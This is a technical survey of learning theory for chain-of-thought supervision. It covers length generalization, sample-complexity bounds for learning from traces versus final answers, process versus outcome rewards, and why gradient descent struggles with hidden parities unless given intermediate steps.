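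This failure appears on very short strings, but in many tasks coverage fails only on longer inputs, which reach states that shorter ones never do. Take a model that adds up a list of single digits and records the running total after each. Ten digits add up to at most 90, so a model trained on lists of ten never has to add 7 to 105. If each total is a single symbol, the traces do not determine that step. If the trace instead contains the digits and carries, as a scratchpad for addition does, each column depends only on two digits and a carry, which have 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations. Short sums can contain all 200, so longer sums introduce no new ones. The number of states is then finite, provided that the model also knows which column to work on, which turns out to be a large part of the problem.

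Restricting the function class can also make up for missing coverage. In the earlier model with one unknown factor *λ*, a single intermediate state determines the step for every number, including those that no training trace reached. A flexible network has no such restriction, and its behavior on unseen states depends on its training.

Exact matching matters because errors can compound. If each step should multiply the state by 1 but the learned step multiplies it by 1.01, the state is 2.7 times its correct value after 100 steps.

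The readout can fail even when every state is right. Suppose a model counts ones and answers whether the count exceeds 15. On training strings of up to ten bits, the answer is always no. The model may learn to count correctly at every length and still always answer no. When a model writes its steps as text, it must also learn when to stop. If every training trace has ten steps, "stop after ten steps" and "stop when the input runs out" fit the data equally well.

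### Finite-state machines

All five premises can hold for finite-state machines. The shortest route to a state never repeats a state, so in a machine with *k* states it takes at most *k* − 1 inputs, and one more input is enough to use any transition from there. The traces and answers for all strings up to length *k* therefore include every transition the machine can use and the answer at every state it can reach. With final answers alone, Chen and colleagues give an exact bound on string length of 2*k* − 2 for *k*-state machines.

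Using traces instead of answers reduces the required string length only modestly, but it can greatly reduce the number of strings. A 20-state machine that reads bits has 40 transitions. Someone who knew the machine could choose 40 strings of at most 20 bits whose traces show all 40 transitions, whereas the guarantee for answers assumes about 550 billion strings. This comparison overstates the advantage of traces because it compares chosen strings with all strings, and choosing strings well would also reduce the number of answers needed.

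Altabaa and colleagues analyze random training strings in an example on length generalization. They assume, roughly, that any state can be reached in at most *ℓ* inputs. A wrong machine must differ from the true one in at least one transition that matters. A random string over an alphabet of |Σ| symbols begins with the path to that transition, followed by the symbol that triggers it, with probability at least |Σ|^−(*ℓ*+1). When it does, the trace rules out the wrong machine. The bound does not depend on the test strings, so it holds for test strings of any length.

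For parity, *ℓ* is 1 and there are two symbols, so each random string of two or more bits rules out any given wrong machine with probability at least 1/4. After 30 such strings, the chance that any of the fifteen wrong machines still fits is below 1%. The bound is much weaker for a machine built like a combination lock. If only one sequence of 19 bits leads to the last state, a random string shows a given transition out of that state with probability about one in a million. The traces still determine the machine, but only once the sample includes that rare string.

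Altabaa and colleagues state the result in terms of CoT information, which measures how readily traces and answers expose hypotheses that give wrong answers. They use a version that allows the training and test distributions to differ. In simulations with training strings of length 5, the measure stayed fairly large as the test strings grew longer. When they instead fixed the test length at 5, it rose with the training length. They warn that the measure may be small when training and test inputs differ. In the parity example with the missing transition, it is exactly zero because the wrong machine matches every training trace, so no number of examples can rule that machine out.

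### Networks with continuous states

A network with continuous states has no finite list of transitions to check. Ahuja and Mansouri state in the abstract of their paper's sixth version that chain-of-thought supervision enables length generalization in higher-capacity counterparts of the architectures they study. They had left scratchpads to future work in an earlier version. The abstract does not give the theorem's conditions, and the argument below is a reconstruction from their proofs for supervision on final answers, not their theorem.

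Suppose a recurrent network's step function *g* can be any continuous function of the previous state and the next input, and the trace gives the state after each input up to length *T*. If a learner with unlimited data reaches zero expected error, its learned step function *g*′ can differ from *g* only on a set of state and input pairs with probability zero. If the training pairs fill a solid region, *g*′ equals *g* throughout it, because continuous functions that agree almost everywhere on such a region agree everywhere on it. By induction, the learned states are then correct on any longer input, as long as each pair of state and input stays inside the region.

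Because the trace supplies the state, this argument does not need the state-space theorem's assumptions that the update is linear and the readout is invertible. The only remaining requirements are coverage and the readout, and their difficulty depends on the task.

| Step, with each input between 0 and 1 | Largest state after 10 inputs | Largest state after 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| halve the state, then add the input | 1.998 | just under 2 |
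| add the input to the state | 10 | 20 |

For the halving model, ten-step traces cover nearly every state that any input can produce. They miss a narrow range just below 2, which only long runs of inputs close to 1 can reach. For the adding model, the traces cover half of the states that twenty inputs can produce, and they don't constrain an unrestricted *g*′ on the other half.

In deep sets, any such theorem must also account for the output function. A trace of partial sums shows what each element contributes, but an unrestricted output function can still change its behavior beyond the largest training total, just as it can when training uses only final answers. A theorem about high-capacity deep sets must therefore restrict the output function, assume that the training totals cover the later ones, or change how the model runs. For example, the model can be run one step at a time, with only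 the running total and one new element as input. It then never receives a long sequence, so a rule that depends on length cannot take effect.

### Steps that depend on a bounded part of the text

When a model writes its working as text, the input to each step usually includes the whole problem, so longer problems produce longer step inputs. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, prove that this brings back the original ambiguity even with a full trace, because any function of *N* tokens has infinitely many extensions to longer inputs. For instance, adding a continuous term that is zero whenever the extra tokens are blank gives a different extension. They argue that better ways of encoding token positions cannot guarantee the right extension, because the codes for later positions never appear in training.

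The proposed remedy is a condition on how the trace is written. In 123 + 567, after the units column is added, the working shows a 0 and a carried 1, and the next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. Suppose a model looks at three windows, each three symbols wide: 123, 567, and the place where the carry stands next to the 0. It can't safely learn that these windows give a 9, because 12342 + 45678 contains the same three windows at the same stage, and there the next digit is 2, from 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. The model can't tell from the windows which column to add next. With wider windows, the same conflict arises in longer numbers.

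Xiao and Liu resolve this by adding a second row to the trace, with a tag under each of the two digits to add and another under the place for the result. The windows around the tagged 2, the tagged 6 and the tagged carry now together give a 9 in every sum that contains all three. Xiao and Liu call a problem (*n*, *r*)-consistent if, for every position in every step, the next symbol is determined by at most *n* windows of *r* neighboring symbols, one of them centered on that position. The windows don't include their locations or the distances between them. Addition with tags is (3, 3)-consistent, while addition on one line is not consistent.

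Because the vocabulary is finite, there are only finitely many combinations of *n* windows. A longer problem has more windows but needs no new rules. If the learner is restricted to rules of this kind and has seen enough combinations in training, it is much like the parity learner that has seen all four transitions. The tags matter because they mark the current place in the work, which is part of the state. The one-line format does not mark that place, so a model has to find it by counting digits, which no fixed set of windows can do for numbers of every length.

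Xiao and Liu also tried a format that turns *a* × *b* into *a* + *a* + … before adding the terms, and it has a similar problem with stopping. At each step, whether the model should write another *a* or move on depends on how many copies it has already written. For large enough *a* and *b*, those copies don't fit in any fixed number of fixed-width windows.

In their main theorem, Xiao and Liu prove that for every (*n*, *r*)-consistent problem, there is a transformer with *n* layers that computes each step correctly at every length. In the construction, the first layer collects the window around each position, each later layer locates one more window, and the last layer maps the combination to a symbol. They note that the theorem proves such a transformer exists but does not guarantee that training will find it. Ahuja and Mansouri draw the same contrast between their own theorems, which cover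 every model that fits the training data, and an earlier paper by Xiao and Liu on when a suitable function exists.

The experiments gave each trained transformer a new problem and let it write all the steps.

| Problem and trace format | Windows that determine a symbol | Longest training problems | Longest test problems | Accuracy on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, two rows | 1 of width 2 | 7 bits | 99 bits | 100% |
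| Arithmetic modulo 7 | 1 of width 17 | 19 symbols | 99 symbols | 100% |
| Addition, one row | no fixed number | 7 digits | 20 digits | failed to generalize |
| Addition, with tags | 3 of width 3 | 7 digits | 20 digits | 100% |
| Multiplication, with tags | 12 of width 3 | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100% |

Division with tags did nearly as well, though it fell short of 100% in three cases, and errors also appeared on other problems when Xiao and Liu tried still longer inputs. The two addition formats were tested on different models. The model for the tagged format had six layers, three that could attend only to nearby symbols and three without position codes. The model for the one-row format had three ordinary layers with relative position codes. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the architecture, since the six-layer model enforces the windows that the theory requires.

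Coverage alone also doesn't explain the perfect score on arithmetic. Even expressions made only of the seven digits, plus signs and times signs allow more than ten billion different windows of width 17. Training used 12.8 million steps of fewer than 20 symbols each, so the model saw at most about 250 million windows. It must have learned something simpler than a table of windows, something it could apply to windows it had never seen.

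Someone also has to design the tags. Xiao and Liu describe an automatic way to make a problem consistent, but it takes too much computation to be practical. In their experiments, they wrote a separate format for each problem, so they had to know a correct procedure in advance.

### Programs learned from execution traces

Pointers that mark the current position in a calculation are older than language-model traces. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas trained a recurrent network on execution traces, which record each subprogram call and its arguments. For addition, the network worked on a grid with rows for the two numbers, the carries and the result, and a pointer in each row. The only digits it received as input were those under the pointers. One subprogram added a single column, another wrote a carry, and another moved the pointers one column to the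 left. The training traces specified every call, so the network did not have to discover the algorithm from answers.

The grid keeps the network's view the same size however long the numbers are, which removes much of the ambiguity that text allows. But the program for a whole sum was a loop that added a column, moved left and repeated until the digits ran out, and the network's internal memory carried over from one round to the next. The network's behavior could therefore depend on how many columns it had already added. After a hundred columns, its memory could hold values that no training trace had produced, and the traces did not determine what the network would then do.

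Jonathon Cai, Richard Shin and Dawn Song (2017) removed this possibility in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. In their traces, the addition program adds one column, moves left and then calls itself to add the remaining columns. The network's memory resets at every call, so each call involves only a few digits and a few decisions, however long the numbers are. They trained recursive programs for addition, bubble sort, topological sort and quicksort.

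Recursion also made it possible to prove that a trained network generalizes. A recursive program consists of base cases, which it solves directly, and rules that reduce a problem to a smaller one. If each call can have only finitely many inputs, a researcher can run the trained network on all of them and compare its calls with the correct ones. If they all match, it follows by induction that the network is correct on every longer problem. This check covers every possible input to a call, regardless of which examples were in the training data.

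The proof assumes that the grid and pointers, which are ordinary code outside the network, work correctly. It also needs traces from a program that someone has already divided into calls with a bounded view. A language model that reads its whole text at every step has no comparable list of inputs, because each new length brings inputs that no shorter problem contained.

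## How much a trace tells the learner, and how much data is needed

The induction argument assumes that the data already determine the step function. The number of examples a learner needs for this, the sample complexity, depends on how quickly the examples rule out wrong candidates. Traces can lower the sample complexity because each example rules out more candidates, and they can also keep it from growing as the chains get longer.

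### The value of one trace

The CoT information of Altabaa and colleagues puts a number on how much an example rules out. Take a candidate *h* whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of inputs. On some inputs, *h* may still produce the same trace and the same answer as the true function, and a training example with such an input doesn't rule it out. Let *q*(*h*) be the probability of drawing such an input. The CoT information is then

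*I*(*ε*) = the smallest value of −ln *q*(*h*) among all candidates whose answers are wrong more than *ε* of the time.

The wrong candidate that is hardest to detect has the smallest value. *I* is ln 2, or about 0.69, if that candidate matches the truth on half of all inputs, and about 4.6 if it matches on only 1%.

For a finite class *H* that contains the true function, this gives a bound in four steps. The learner returns any function that fits all the traces and answers it has seen.

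1. One random example fails to expose a given wrong candidate with probability at most exp(−*I*).
2. All of *m* independent examples fail to expose it with probability at most exp(−*mI*).
3. There are at most |*H*| wrong candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |*H*| exp(−*mI*).
4. This is no more than *δ* once *m* reaches (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *I*(*ε*).

With that many examples, every function that still fits has an answer error of at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

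The same argument works when the learner sees only answers. A wrong candidate then matches the answer to a random example with probability at most 1 − *ε*, which is less than exp(−*ε*), so *ε* replaces *I*(*ε*) in the formula. A candidate can't match both the trace and the answer more often than it matches the answer, so *I*(*ε*) is never smaller than *ε*. Traces therefore never make this bound worse, as long as the class contains the true function along with its trace. One trace can replace roughly *I*(*ε*)/*ε* answers.

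That ratio can be close to 1, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the task is to say whether a number is prime, and the trace is the number written backwards. If the class allows every combination of a trace rule and an answer rule, then every wrong answer rule is paired with the right trace rule in some function. The trace can't rule out any of these functions, so the learner does no better than with the answers alone. At the other extreme, suppose the trace is the source code of the function that produced the answer. Then no two functions in the class share a trace, *I* is infinite, and a single example identifies the function.

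Parity is near the low end. On random four-bit strings, the hardest wrong two-state machine to detect is the one that goes from *odd* back to *even* on a 0. Its trace matches the parity machine's on 8 of the 16 strings, so *I* is 0.69, and by the formula the learner needs 11 traces to reach 99% confidence. With answers alone, the hardest wrong machines to detect are right on 9 of the 16 strings, and the learner needs 13 answers. The saving is small because the answer in parity already gives the machine's final state.

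Altabaa and colleagues also prove that the learner can't do much better than the formula. The candidate that is hardest to detect fits all *m* examples with probability exp(−*mI*). If *m* is less than ln(1/*δ*)/*I*(*ε*), then with probability at least *δ* the sample fits both the truth and a function with answer error of at least *ε*, and no learning method can tell which of the two produced the data. This lower bound depends on *I* in the same way as the upper bound, but it leaves out the size of the class. A further result accounts for the size by counting how many functions in the class give clearly different answers. But it uses an average of the information between pairs of functions instead of the smallest value, so the upper and lower bounds don't quite match.

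### Predicted and measured savings

The formula is easy to test on classes small enough to search completely. Altabaa and colleagues drew a finite-state machine at random as the target. The trace lists the states the machine visits, and the answer indicates only whether the last state is the accepting one. The learner found every machine that fit its sample and returned one at random. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

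| Class | Setting | Predicted saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machines | strings of 10 symbols | about 600-fold | between 100-fold and 1,000-fold |
| Iterated linear thresholds | 16 steps, each using the last 8 bits | about 6-fold | about 5-fold |

The savings apply to reaching zero or nearly zero error. For the machines, the predicted saving grew rapidly with the length of the training strings. A longer string takes the machine through more of its transitions, and the trace shows all of them, while the answer is still a single yes or no.

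In the second class, the model writes one bit at a time. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the previous eight bits is at least zero, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. The sixteenth new bit is the answer. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 such functions. For the one that Altabaa and colleagues used, *I* was about 0.32, while the smallest nonzero answer error in the class was about 0.05. At 99% confidence, the formulas require about 42 traces or about 270 answers. The gap between the two classes probably arises because the name of the next state fully determines a transition, while a threshold bit shows only whether a sum was at least zero.

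These figures come from one true function in each class, so the 600 reflects that machine more than traces in general. The learner also searched the whole class, which nobody can do with a neural network. The simulations do show that the measure predicts the saving well across two cases that differ by a factor of 100.

A partial trace can capture most of the benefit. When Altabaa and colleagues showed the learner only the first few states of each ten-symbol run, the CoT information rose with each additional state, then leveled off. The early states already contained most of the information that distinguished the candidates.

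Traces are usually harder to collect than answers, so mixtures of the two are of practical interest. If the learner gets *γ* plain answers along with each trace, the denominator of the bound becomes *γε* + *I*(*ε*), so the contributions of the two kinds of evidence add. Where a trace is worth 600 answers, the learner needs 600 extra answers per trace to halve the number of traces, compared with six for the threshold class.

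The bound can also depend on the complexity of the true function instead of the size of the class. If the learner picks the function with the shortest description among those that fit the data, the length of the true function's description replaces ln |*H*|. The bound then covers infinite classes, such as all finite-state machines.

### How the cost grows with the length of the chain

CoT information describes one task at a time. Researchers have separately studied how the sample complexity changes as the number of steps *T* increases, when all that is known about the class is how flexible its step functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*. For functions that output 0 or 1, it is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs.

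Joshi and colleagues found that the number of training examples needed grows at most like *d* log *T* with traces and at most like *dT* without them. Both bounds come from counting the ways the class can behave on the training data. With *m* traces, the learner sees all *mT* texts from which the model produced a token. A class of VC dimension *d* can label *mT* texts in roughly (*mT*)ᵈ ways, and the logarithm of that number grows like *d* log *T*. With answers alone, the learner can't see the intermediate tokens, so the count has to include up to 2ᵀ possible continuations of each prompt. Replacing *T* with 2ᵀ in the count turns *d* log *T* into *dT*.

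The linear growth can happen. Suppose a model is given a number from 1 to 20, writes out a 20-bit password, and then repeats the bit at that position. Each possible password gives one function in the class. After a given text, the model writes a password bit of 1 only if the text matches its password so far and the next bit is 1. For any two such texts, some combination of outputs is therefore impossible. If the texts, each followed by a 1, contradict each other, the outputs can't both be 1. Otherwise one contains the other, and a 1 after the longer text implies a 1 after the shorter. So the VC dimension is 1, the lowest it can be for a class with more than one function.

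One trace reveals the whole password, while one answer reveals only one bit. A learner that has seen ten of the twenty positions can only guess the rest, so it is wrong on a quarter of new problems on average. Joshi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. For every *d* and *T*, there are classes in which any learner with fewer than *dT*/2 answers has an error of at least a quarter with probability at least 0.8.

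For any class of finite VC dimension, Hanneke and colleagues removed the remaining dependence on *T* from the upper bound on the number of traces needed. Their proof builds a majority vote from small subsets of the training data. In exchange, the bound contains the dual VC dimension, which measures flexibility with the roles of functions and inputs exchanged and can be exponentially larger than *d*.

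When the learner sees only answers, the amount of data needed can grow with the chain length *T* at almost any rate between constant and linear. For any such rate that never decreases, and for which a chain of *a* + *b* steps needs no more data than chains of *a* and *b* steps combined, some class matches it up to a factor of two. The password example suggests why. If only √*T* of the written bits are secret and the rest are filler, the answers can reveal only √*T* bits. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single dimension of the step functions determines for which classes the data requirement grows more slowly than linearly, and by how much. Knowing only the VC dimension of a model class is therefore not enough to predict whether learning without traces will take slightly more data or far more.

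Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked the same question about a learner that gets its problems one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. Here the measure is the total number of wrong answers the learner gives. For a single step, the best achievable number is the Littlestone dimension *L* of the class. With traces, *L* is still achievable at every chain length. The learner keeps all the functions that fit the traces so far and predicts the next trace by choosing the one whose matching functions have the largest Littlestone dimension. At most one possible trace can leave that dimension unchanged, so each mistake lowers it by at least one. With answers alone, the number of mistakes can grow with the chain length, but at most logarithmically, and again nearly every growth rate up to that limit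 occurs.

An online learner can be converted into one that learns from a random sample, which gives another bound that does not depend on *T*. But this bound depends on the Littlestone dimension, which can be infinite even for very simple classes. For example, functions that indicate whether a number exceeds a threshold have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the converted bound is useless for them.

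*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that learning to reproduce an entire chain from traces takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token, even though one wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong. For binary tokens, the number of examples is proportional to (*d* + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*. No learner can improve on this in general, because a one-step chain is an ordinary prediction problem. For larger vocabularies, the DS dimension, which generalizes *d*, takes its place.

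Li's proof uses a new measure, the parity dimension, which lies below the DS dimension and doesn't increase when the model runs for more steps. The proof needs this measure because the DS dimension of the full chains can be larger than that of the single step. In one class Li found, it rises from 2 to at least 3.

Li's learner is impractical because it has to build a graph of every set of chains that the class could produce on the training problems and the new one, and rebuild it for each new problem. Li also gave a class for which simply returning one function that fits the traces requires the extra factor of log *T*. Such a function has to be right at every step of a new chain, and its few mistakes may occur at any step.

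In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) avoid this problem by training several functions on random resamples of the data and letting them vote on each token. On most new problems, most of the functions are right at each step, although different ones may be wrong at different steps, so the vote produces the correct chain. The method reaches the optimal rate for binary tokens and comes within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size for larger vocabularies. For 99% confidence, it trains 18 functions for chains of 1,000 steps and 28 for chains of a million.

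Running 28 models instead of one takes much more computation, so they also show how to train a single function to imitate the vote. This requires no more worked examples, but it does require unlabeled prompts, about 160,000 for 10,000 original traces of 1,000 steps. The length of the chain therefore still affects how much computation and how many unlabeled prompts are needed, but not how many worked examples.

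For binary tokens and a class of VC dimension *d*, the bounds compare as follows, leaving out the dependence on accuracy and confidence.

| Training data | Learner | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | any function that fits | *dT* in the worst case |
| Traces | any function that fits | *d* log *T* |
| Traces | majority vote from small subsets | *d* times the dual VC dimension, up to logarithms |
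| Traces | converted online learner | *L*, possibly infinite |
| Traces | graph over possible chains | *d* |
| Traces | vote of functions trained on resamples | *d* |

All of these results describe growth rates, not how much data a project needs. The constant in the proof for the vote is at least 87,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the number of traces is at least 87,000 times the VC dimension. Real learners presumably do far better, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

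### When answers are as good as traces

The simplest argument against traces concerns finite classes. Joshi and colleagues point out that a class of |*F*| step functions produces at most |*F*| different mappings from problems to answers, regardless of the number of steps. About (2/*ε*)(ln |*F*| + ln(1/*δ*)) answers are therefore enough for any *T*. This bound also applies to the password class. A 20-bit password gives 2²⁰ functions, so ln |*F*| grows with the length of the password.

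There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits. About 140,000 answers are enough to learn any one of them to 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, whether it runs for a hundred steps or a billion. Most of the intermediate results of a long-running program carry no new information about its code, because the code contains only 1,000 bits. However, nobody knows a computationally feasible way to find the program that fits the answers, and Joshi and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest reason to train on traces.

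Linear thresholds are a more modest example. Here, each new bit depends on a weighted sum of the last *n* bits, with arbitrary real weights. Joshi and colleagues showed that a number of answers proportional to *n*² is enough at every chain length. Hanneke and colleagues lowered the number of traces needed to order *n*, and Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that it can't be lower. The number of answers needed without traces is somewhere between order *n* and order *n*², so these results don't settle whether traces reduce the amount of data needed.

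In the online version, Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes is of order *n*² with or without traces, so traces reduce it by at most a constant factor. The proof uses weights for which, on suitable prompts, the first bit the model writes is the result of an ordinary threshold test and every later bit copies it, so the trace only repeats the answer. A linear threshold model need not behave this way on other prompts, but an opponent who chooses the problems can use only the prompts where it does.

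The results so far are about models that always write the same chain for the same prompt, but language models usually draw each token at random. This randomness can greatly increase the number of problems needed to learn from final answers alone. Doron-Arad and colleagues built a pair of random generators that are easy to tell apart one token at a time. After *M* steps, however, their final answers are so similar that telling them apart takes on the order of 4ᴹ problems, or about four million for 11 steps. This pair is an extreme case, but it shows that the logarithmic upper bound for learning from answers alone doesn't extend to models that sample their tokens.

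### Grading every step or only the outcome

A related debate concerns reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own chains and receives rewards for them. Process supervision gives it a reward for each step, while outcome supervision gives it only the total for the chain. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under a standard assumption about the data, outcome supervision needs more examples than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps *H*. They dispute the belief that totals are much less informative, which has led developers to pay for large amounts of step-by-step grading.

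In their method, the learner fits a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards in each recorded chain add up as closely as possible to the known total. It then uses that rule to fill in the missing step rewards and continues as if a grader had supplied them.

Suppose a task has two steps and the model can choose A or B at each. The total rewards for AA, AB, BA and BB show how much choosing B instead of A changes the reward at each step. They don't determine the individual rewards, since adding 1 to every reward at step one and subtracting 1 from every reward at step two leaves the totals unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because it never changes which chain is best.

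The coverage assumption limits how many times more often the new policy can reach any state and action than the policy that generated the data. This can be much weaker than requiring the same limit for entire chains. Suppose the data come from choosing A or B at random for 20 steps, with only one state at each step. A policy that always chooses A takes each action at most twice as often as the random policy does, but it produces the chain of twenty As about a million times as often.

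For language models, the advantage of the weaker condition disappears if the state is the whole text so far. Different texts are then always different states, so the last state and action contain the entire chain, and covering them means covering the chain. The polynomial factor also matters, because in the bound of Jia and colleagues the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows like *H*³, so going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies it by 125. They conclude that any observed gap between the two kinds of grading probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the totals. That seems fair for tasks where many chains pass through the same states.

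*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, considers a verifier that learns to check chains of *n* steps. It derives that learning from outcome labels takes more examples than learning from step labels, by a factor on the order of *n*/ln *n*, because a learner that knows only that a chain failed has to search for the step that went wrong. The factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps, which the thesis also reports measuring, and about 21.7 for 100 steps. This result is compatible with a gap that is at most polynomial in the number of steps. Whether a factor of 20 justifies grading every step depends on how much more step labels cost than outcome labels.

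None of this supports answer-only supervision in the sense of the earlier sections. In the data that Jia and colleagues study, the learner sees every step of every chain under both schemes, and one scheme only lacks the grades for those steps. A learner given just problems and final answers also lacks the steps themselves.

### Training and testing at different lengths

Nearly all of these guarantees assume that training and test problems come from the same distribution and have the same number of steps. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser state this assumption for their bagging result. Li allows chains of different lengths in the same data set, for instance when the model writes until it produces an end marker. But the new problems still come from the training distribution, so chains much longer than any in a large sample are rare, and the bound can hold even if the model fails on them. A bound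 that is independent of *T* means that long chains take no more examples to learn from than short ones, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on short chains will work on long ones.

An infinite password shows that the two claims are distinct. Suppose the model writes out the password's bits in order, and the answer after *T* steps is the *T*-th bit. The VC dimension is still 1. For any *T*, one trace of *T* steps is enough to learn the *T*-step task perfectly, so the number of traces needed does not depend on *T*. But even a million such traces give no information about bit *T* + 1, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Formal time-invariance holds here too, but it doesn't help predict that bit.

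Without a limit on the VC dimension, the amount of data a task needs can depend even more strangely on its number of steps. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a class in which every task with an even number of steps needs no training data, while the tasks with an odd number of steps can't be learned at all, even from traces.

Altabaa and colleagues also define CoT information for the case where the training and test distributions differ. It is still the smallest value of −ln *q*(*h*), with *q*(*h*) computed on the training inputs, but the minimum is now taken over the candidates whose answers are wrong with probability greater than *ε* on the *test* inputs. The four steps of the earlier proof still hold, and they now bound the error at test time. However, the measure is no longer guaranteed to be at least *ε*. It can even be zero, as it was for the parity traces that never showed one of the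 transitions.

Parity shows how much this changes the comparison with answers. Suppose all the training strings have four bits and the test strings have five. One of the sixteen machines tracks whether the number of *zeros* is even. It is right on every four-bit string, because the number of zeros is even exactly when the number of ones is, but wrong on every five-bit string. For a learner that sees only answers, the measure is therefore zero, and no number of training examples is enough to learn the function. A trace rules out this machine at the first bit. The hardest candidate to detect is still the one that matches half of the training traces, so a learner that sees traces needs the same 11 as before. On the training distribution, by contrast, traces only reduced the number of examples needed from 13 to 11.

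This also helps explain why the measure stayed fairly large in the automaton experiments as the test strings grew. Changing the test strings affects only which candidates count as wrong, not how quickly the training traces expose each one. In a finite class, the measure therefore has a floor, set by the hardest candidate to expose among those that go wrong at some length. If even that candidate differs from the truth on a reasonable share of short traces, the measure stays fairly large at every test length. The floor is zero if the training strings are too short to show some transition that affects longer answers. Longer *training* strings raise the measure because their traces show more transitions.

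## Whether gradient training finds the right step

The learners in the previous section could search the whole hypothesis class for a function that fits the data. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, so it finds the right function only if small changes toward that function reduce the error. When the network is trained only on final answers, such changes often don't reduce the error, even if the data rule out every other function.

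### Why gradient descent struggles with a hidden parity

The standard example is a harder version of the parity machine. The input has *d* bits, but the answer is the parity of only *k* of them, and the learner doesn't know which. Each labeled example gives one equation modulo 2 about which bits count. Slightly more than *d* random examples usually determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations in about *d*³ operations.

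Gradient descent relies on partly correct solutions having a lower loss than wrong ones, which isn't the case for parity. Suppose the parity depends on 16 bits and the model uses only 15 of them. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model is right half the time. Every other wrong set of bits does equally badly, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs.

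Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. With squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through the correlation between the target and the derivatives of the model's output. The 2ᵈ possible parities are uncorrelated with one another, so any function's squared correlations with them add up to at most its mean square. Averaged over the possible targets, the square of the correlation in the gradient is therefore at most *G*²/2ᵈ, where *G* measures the size of the derivatives. For 30 bits, this correlation is typically at least 30,000 times smaller than *G*. The bound holds for every architecture. In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

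A tiny signal doesn't prove that learning fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Proofs of failure therefore add errors to the gradients. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki show that an adversary who adds exponentially small errors can keep any polynomial number of gradient steps from beating chance, if *k* grows in proportion to *d* and the training set is exponentially large. Their guarantee for smaller training sets is weaker. Rounding errors on a real computer can be as small as the adversary's, but they aren't chosen to mislead the learner.

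The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown. When all the bits count, there is only one possible target. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent learns this full parity efficiently if each starting weight is randomly plus or minus the same value, but not if enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights.

### What intermediate parities change

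Suppose the trace gives the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on. Each new entry depends on only two earlier symbols, the previous entry and one more bit. If 32 of 64 input bits are relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets but only 2,016 pairs of input bits, so a learner that has to find one pair at a time has a much easier search.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that a neural network can use this help, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They arranged the intermediate parities as a tree, which combines bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Their model is a simple recurrent network that reads the input followed by the trace. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, one random example at a time, with teacher forcing, which means the network receives the correct earlier steps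 as input during training, even where it would have made a mistake. Training changes only the matrix that carries the hidden state forward. The input weights, output weights and starting state keep their random values.

The resources needed to learn a step in this setup grow exponentially with the number of earlier symbols it depends on. Without the tree, the answer depends directly on *d*/2 bits. Each step in the tree depends on only two symbols, so the number of examples, the number of updates and the network size are all polynomial in *d* when the learner has traces. Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT, a 2018 language model. It learned 32-bit problems easily with traces, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

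Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. At the start of training, attention gives every earlier symbol the same weight, and a fixed feedforward layer roughly squares the average. The square contains the product of every pair of symbols. If the next entry in the trace is the parity of bits 1 and 4, only the product of those two bits correlates with it. The gradient therefore increases the attention on bits 1 and 4, with a signal of order 1/*d*², where *d* is the number of input bits. For 64 bits, *d*² is about 4,000. When training uses only answers and 32 bits are relevant, the corresponding bound shrinks the signal by a factor of more than a billion.

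With teacher forcing and somewhat more than *d*² examples, one large gradient step is enough to learn any such parity. But the feedforward layer is built to turn the average of two bits into their parity, and attention depends only on position, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

Without teacher forcing, the model trains on its own generated steps, and errors in early steps hide the signal for later ones. To fix this, Kim and Suzuki use a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones become informative, and they round the weights to whole numbers after each update. The model then learns one level of the tree per update, so 32 relevant bits take five updates.

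The experiments used 64-bit inputs, 32 relevant bits and 100,000 examples, with small learning rates and no rounding. The model trained on answers never did better than guessing. The model trained on traces without teacher forcing or the filter got better at the steps, but its final answers were still no better than guesses. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem. Even here, having the trace in the training data was not enough, and success depended on how training used it.

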